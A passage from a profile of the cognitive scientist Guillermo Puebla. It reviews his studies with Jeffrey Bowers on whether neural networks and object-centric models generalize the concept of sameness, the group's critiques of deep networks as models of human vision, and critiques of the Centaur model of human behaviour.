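Funke and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different task, telling closed outlines from open ones. Their ResNet-50 was 99.95% accurate on familiar kinds of image, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or color of the lines. They thought this suggested that the network solved the task differently from people, but said it was as hard to prove that the network did not understand the concept as to prove that it did. Their evidence agrees with Puebla's, but they drew a more cautious conclusion.

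The results for these networks are weaker evidence about convolutional networks (CNNs) in general. "It's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem," Puebla told Quanta Magazine, though he thought they might be part of the solution if combined with something else. Christina Funke agreed that the networks were not generalizing the concept, but advised against claiming that such networks could never learn it. Santoro pointed out that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, and said it was up to researchers to find the conditions under which they learn the right one.

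I find Funke and Santoro more convincing here.

Varied training improved the networks' scores considerably, and ten sets of simple drawings are a small sample of what a network could learn from. The fifth simulation is evidence against the networks, since training on all ten sets still didn't carry over to most of the newer ones. But it can't show what would happen with a hundred sets or a different kind of pretraining. The conclusion is best limited to the networks tested by 2022. Tartaglini and colleagues challenged it in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023).

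Puebla and Bowers suggest that a network needs to represent objects and roles separately and bind them dynamically, as DORA does. As in Puebla's study of the restaurant stories, they did not run a model with binding on the same test. They mention a promising model by Taylor Webb and colleagues that had applied "same" and "different" to completely new objects, but it received each object as a separate image, and the objects were simple printed characters.

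### The group's papers on models of human vision

Puebla also co-authored three broader papers. Bowers was first author on two of them, and Valerio Biscione, another member of the lab, was first author on the third.

The best-known paper is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023. Puebla was the seventh of 13 authors. Many researchers had called deep neural networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues reply that a good prediction doesn't show that two systems work alike. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (Puebla's former supervisor). A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though their mechanisms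 have nothing in common.

They mainly criticize the use of benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behavior. Brain-Score draws partly on experiments in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered images, for instance by showing objects as photographs or as line drawings. Comparing results across these conditions can reveal whether a network relies on shape or on texture and color, but Brain-Score averages over them, so the comparison is lost. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one thing at a time and check whether people and networks respond in the same way. They say networks tested this way account for almost no findings from psychology.

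The clock example makes a sound point about prediction, but the article's broader conclusion has the same problem as the same-different study. A failed experiment counts against a particular network trained in a particular way, and another network might pass. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in psychology's own models, which can't identify objects in ordinary photographs. The speaker in *Low-Level Visual Psychophysics*, a talk the group hosted, agreed that training networks on benchmarks is a bad way to model human vision, but worried that the article could leave readers too pessimistic about deep learning and steer its practitioners away from the subject. Bowers and his coauthors, again including Puebla, published a follow-up, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, in the same volume of the journal.

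The second paper Bowers led, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. New outlines from the original program are not a severe test of whether a network has learned "same", because a network relying on a quirk of that program's drawings would also pass. Filled shapes are a more severe test. In *Deep Problems*, Bowers and colleagues add that a model should be likely to fail only if it is wrong in some relevant way. The arrows meet that condition less well, because a network could fail on them just by not registering which way they point.

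Biscione led the third paper, *Introducing the MindSet benchmark for comparing DNNs to human vision*, a 2023 conference paper. Puebla was the sixth of 12 authors. MindSet is a toolbox for comparing networks with people in the way the group had been asking for.

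## What has he done since returning to Chile?

Puebla returned to Chile in 2023 for a postdoctoral post at the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) in Santiago. He then became an assistant professor at the Universidad de Tarapacá, where he had earned his first degree. The older CV on Puebla's website lists him in the university's Instituto de Alta Investigación (institute for advanced research) from 2023, while the February 2026 CV of Puebla Ramírez lists him in the economics and administration school from 2024. He may have moved between the two, although ANID dates the economics post to 2023 as well. He is still a research associate at CENIA, which funded his part of his largest study since Bristol.

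### Four tests of sameness

In their 2022 study, Puebla and Bowers found that giving a network each shape separately helped it tell "same" from "different", but not enough. Other groups were building object-centric models, neural networks designed to separate a scene into individual objects before reasoning about them. Some said their models could reason abstractly. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Puebla and Bowers compared six such models with ResNet-50. Puebla wrote the software, did the analysis and drafted the paper. The journal *Neural Networks* published it in 2025, but the scores below are from the 2024 preprint.

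Most earlier work had used only the same-different task. Puebla and Bowers took three tasks from David Premack's 1983 work on reasoning in primates and added one of their own, the second-order task:

- **Match-to-sample:** there is one shape at the top and two below. Which of the lower shapes is identical to the top one?
- **Same-different:** are two shapes identical?
- **Second-order same-different:** there are two pairs of shapes. Do both pairs show the same relation, so that both are "same" pairs or both are "different" pairs?
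- **Relational match-to-sample:** there is one pair at the top and two pairs below. Which lower pair shows the same relation as the top pair?

A general sense of similarity is enough to pass match-to-sample. In same-different and relational match-to-sample, the shapes in one pair may look nothing like those in the other, so the model has to compare relations. Fewer species pass same-different than match-to-sample, and fewer still pass relational match-to-sample. Children also begin to pass the tasks in that order as they get older.

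Puebla and Bowers trained ten copies of each model on the random closed outlines from their earlier study. They used 28,000 images for each of the first two tasks, 98,000 for the third and 196,000 for the fourth. They then tested the models on 13 unfamiliar sets of images, including the filled shapes, arrows and connected squares from 2022.

The six models isolate objects in different ways. RViT and CLIP-ViT are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to relate the patches to one another. OCRA and GAMR attend to one part of the image after another, and GAMR stores what it finds in a memory. SA-RN and OCRAbs use a method called Slot Attention, in which a fixed number of "slots" compete for each position in the image:

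share of position *i* going to slot *k* = exp(match of *k* with *i*) / Σⱼ exp(match of *j* with *i*)

If there are only two slots, and one matches a position with strength 2 and the other with strength 0, the first gets about 88% of that position and the second gets 12%. The model then updates each slot using its share of the positions and repeats the competition. After a few rounds, the slots tend to settle on separate objects.

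The table gives each model's average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar sets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order | Relational match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| GAMR | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| OCRAbs | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| OCRA | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
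| RViT | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SA-RN | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On match-to-sample, ResNet-50 had scored 99.2% with the familiar kind of outline, so its accuracy fell far more than the object-centric models' did. But even OCRA did well on only six of the 13 sets. On the two harder tasks, only GAMR and CLIP-ViT beat ResNet-50.

Some of the low scores have little to do with generalization, because the models hadn't learned the tasks well in the first place. RViT and SA-RN never learned the two harder tasks, even with familiar outlines, and OCRA reached only 75.8% and 63.4% on them. The fairest evidence about generalization on the harder tasks therefore comes from GAMR and CLIP-ViT, which learned them but still got nearly 30% of the unfamiliar images wrong.

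Puebla and Bowers also checked which parts of an image affected each model's answer. Their method fades the image in from black and adds up how much each pixel changes the output along the way. ResNet-50 tended to use the whole canvas, while most of the object-centric models concentrated on the shapes. They concluded that object-centric models are good at separating objects, but that this isn't enough for reasoning about relations. I think the first claim is well supported. The second has the same difficulty as the 2022 study, because a model can attend to an arrow without encoding which way it points.

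CLIP-ViT's scores make that difficulty more serious. They stay between 70.7% and 72.7% from the easiest task to the hardest, but vary a lot from one set of shapes to another. If CLIP-ViT's main problem were comparing relations, it should have done clearly worse on the tasks that require more comparison. Its main problem may be telling certain shapes apart.

In the last simulation, Puebla and Bowers gave ResNet-50, GAMR and CLIP-ViT more varied training, using ten sets of images, and tested them on the other four. The models generalized best on match-to-sample. GAMR did best overall, but it did worse on same-different than on match-to-sample, and worse still on the two hardest tasks. Puebla and Bowers point out that this resembles the order of difficulty for animals and children. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two hardest tasks also had four or six shapes in each image instead of two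 or three, and no people or animals took these versions of the tests.

Smithsonian Magazine reported the study as a success for object-centric models, quoting the 86.4% and 65.1% from match-to-sample, the task where their advantage over ResNet-50 was largest. The magazine also wrongly described the training shapes as regular polygons, which were one of the unfamiliar sets.

### Did CLIP learn "same"?

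The study included CLIP-ViT because Tartaglini and colleagues had challenged Puebla and Bowers' 2022 conclusion using a CLIP model. CLIP learns from captioned pictures, and training makes its code for each picture similar to its code for that picture's caption. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a same-different set much like Puebla's and found that it generalized to seven of his sets that it had not been trained on. They concluded that deep neural networks can learn a generalizable relation of sameness.

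Puebla and Bowers replied that this test had left out four of their 13 sets, and that those four were among the hardest. When they trained CLIP-ViT themselves and tested it on all 13, it did not score highly on seven of them. They said this cast "serious doubts" on the claim.

Both sides are partly right. CLIP-ViT did well on about half the sets, including the filled shapes ResNet-50 had failed on in 2022, while ResNet-50 did well on only two, so different pretraining clearly helped. But a model that recognizes sameness in filled polygons and not in other simple drawings doesn't have the general concept that the title of Tartaglini's paper implies. The two groups disagree less about what CLIP did than about how much generalization is enough. Tartaglini and her colleague Sheridan Feucht shared their code with Puebla and Bowers for the new tests.

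The study tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Its scores are a poor guide to how well the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 would do. Those models answer questions about pictures in words, differ from CLIP-ViT in size and training, and can work through a problem in several steps before answering.

### One inverted pixel

The other dispute, with Taylor Webb and colleagues, was over the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), the model that Puebla and Bowers had called promising in 2022. ESBN takes a separate image of each object, turns it into a code, and compares that code with those already in its memory. A separate controller learns to answer from the results of these comparisons.

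When Puebla and Bowers tried to train ESBN on their own shapes, it couldn't learn the task. They then made two versions of the images, one with every shape in the center of its image and one with the shapes in random positions. ESBN learned the task with the centered shapes in fewer than 20 passes through the training data and generalized perfectly to every unfamiliar set, but it learned nothing with the randomly placed shapes.

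Two identical, centered shapes make images that match pixel for pixel, so they get identical codes. Comparing identical codes gives the highest possible value, and any difference lowers it. The controller only has to learn to answer "same" when the comparison gives that highest value. Puebla and Bowers found that training had changed the controller but not the part that encodes images.

They then gave the trained networks pairs of random-noise images, in which the second was a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted. The networks' output probability for "same" was almost 1 for exact copies and fell to almost 0 when a single pixel was inverted.

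Webb and colleagues had already responded to earlier reports that ESBN failed when objects moved or backgrounds changed, saying that ESBN assumes another system has separated the objects from the scene. Puebla and Bowers think the noise test rules out this explanation, since ESBN was comparing whole canvases. I agree with them about ESBN. Two views of the same object in an ordinary scene almost never match pixel for pixel, so a detector of exact copies would be of little use even if a good system found the objects first.

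Webb's group had also built a successor, OCRAbs, which does separate objects, using Slot Attention. It then compares each pair of object codes, *a* and *b*:

relation(*a*, *b*) = (*aW* · *bW*) *V*

*W* and *V* are sets of learned connection strengths. The dot product in the middle reduces the two codes to a single number. Suppose *W* leaves the codes unchanged and two objects have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Comparing either object with itself gives 1, and comparing the two gives 0. Later stages receive this number and the objects' positions but not their features, so a rule such as "answer 'same' when the number is high" should in principle work for any object.

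OCRAbs learned all 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test and, in Webb's experiments, generalized on a simplified relational matching task. On Puebla and Bowers' harder tasks, it did about as well as ResNet-50. They say this directly contradicts the claim that its comparison step produces abstract relations.

However, the model may be failing because it gives different shapes nearly the same code, not because its comparison step is faulty. OCRAbs had learned to pick out objects from the outlines in the 23 problems, and that part of the model stayed fixed afterwards, as in Webb's own experiments, so it could not adapt to filled shapes or arrows. Giving the comparison step accurate codes for the unfamiliar shapes would show which part was failing.

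### Binding and shape

Puebla and Bowers end with two suggestions for better models. One is dynamic binding, which DORA does through timing. Researchers had long thought this use of timing was incompatible with the way deep neural networks learn. Puebla and Bowers point to newer networks in which each unit's activity is a complex number, which has a size and an angle (its phase). The size can represent how active a unit is and the phase can represent when it fires, so units with the same phase are bound together. This might let a deep network learn from data and still have something like DORA's binding.

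The other suggestion is that a network might do better with arrows and connected squares if it represented relations between the parts of a shape. There is good evidence that people represent even a simple outline as an arrangement of parts, whereas object-centric models mostly group pixels that are alike in color, texture or position.

Puebla's current grant as principal investigator is also about shape. According to Puebla Ramírez, the ANID grant runs from 2024 to 2027 and covers 3D symmetry and shape constancy in infants and deep neural networks. Shape constancy is the ability to recognize a shape from different angles. In the four sameness tasks, identical shapes differed only in position, but when a solid object turns, its outline changes too, so recognizing it takes more than matching outlines. Comparing infants with networks could also help with a weakness of the earlier studies, which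 assumed how people would do instead of testing them.

He is a co-investigator on a second ANID project, Felipe Munoz-Rubke's 2025–2029 study of brain activity and behavior during innovation. Until 2024 he was also a co-investigator on Rodrigo Ferrer-Urbina's project on why people believe health disinformation.

### Back to categories

Puebla has also continued the work on categories that he began with Sergio Chaigneau, now joined by Nicolás Marchant. In 2025 the three published *Rules in the mist* in *Cognition*, with Marchant as first author. The paper is about the probabilistic rules that emerge when people categorize things under uncertainty.

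*Rationally uncertain*, a 2024 conference paper by the same three and Tadeg Quillien, deals with two rules of causal reasoning that people often break. One is screening off, which people broke in the 2014 artifact experiments by using information that the immediate causes made irrelevant. The other is explaining away, by which learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely explanation for wet grass. The paper's title suggests that breaking these rules may be rational for someone who is uncertain.

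### Centaur, a model of everything?

In July 2025, Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich and his colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama, trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They said it could predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language.

*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 preprint, accepts that Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, and calls the collection of experiments a valuable resource. But it makes three objections to the model. First, Centaur had not faced severe tests, so nobody knows whether it reproduces the effects that matter for psychological theory. Second, it lacks basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions produce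 highly implausible behavior. Third, even if Centaur behaved like a person, predicting people's choices would not explain how they think.

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh credit the criticisms to Bowers and colleagues. Puebla's February 2026 CV doesn't list the preprint, but lists a *Science* article about Centaur under media coverage. That article, which Kritik Bakış reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), quotes Bowers and mentions his colleagues without naming Puebla. It also quotes Federico Adolfi and Rachel Heaton, who had co-written *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* with Bowers and Puebla. Bowers called Centaur "absurd". He and his colleagues had found that it could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

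The digit result is a fair illustration of the second objection, since limited short-term memory is among the best-known facts about human thought. The reaction times are weaker evidence, because a language model can only write a number when asked for one. The test shows that it will write an impossible reaction time, which reveals little about how it makes choices.

Two other groups have run tests that bear on the first objection. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting a person's next choice and producing a whole series of choices. The usual measure of prediction is

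error = −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice)

averaged over all the choices. A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 0.8 has an error of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of 0.69.

In one game, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. People tend to stick with a machine for a while, so a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right. But if that model plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same machine after the switch. Centaur did something similar in some runs. It predicted choices in this game better than the original Llama, but adapted less well to the switch when playing alone. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people. In a second game, for which Namazova and colleagues had human data, Centaur predicted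 choices well, but when playing alone it did not, unlike people, explore more when it had more turns left.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed Centaur's instructions in four of the tasks where it predicted people best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialized cognitive models in all four. When they left only the sequence of choices, it outperformed those models in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the data and doesn't truly understand instructions.

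I find this less persuasive than Namazova's result. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and a record full of other choices is good evidence that the participant wasn't following an order to press J. Removing the instructions still left a description of each turn and its payoff, from which a reader could work out much of the task. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

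Binz and his colleagues do not appear to have replied to the preprint. In The New York Times (2025), Binz based his general case for Centaur partly on a game like Rock, Paper, Scissors. In an earlier study, people could work out the strategies of human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur showed the same difference, which Binz takes as a sign that it has picked up something important about human thought. This is better evidence than another high score because Centaur reproduced a human weakness as well as a human strength. It doesn't explain how people work out a strategy, so it doesn't answer the third objection. Binz also suggests using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting participants. Centaur wouldn't need to explain anything for that purpose, but it would need to behave realistically without a record of human choices to follow. Namazova and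 colleagues found that it often didn't.

### Teaching and public work

Puebla taught a postgraduate course on generative AI and language models at CENIA in 2024, and undergraduate introductions to AI and deep learning at Tarapacá in 2025. He also joined a working group on the future of work in 2024 and one called "Seguridad e Inteligencia Artificial" in 2025, both at Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, a Chilean foundation. *Seguridad* can mean safety or security. His February 2026 CV lists no publications on AI alignment or risks from AI.
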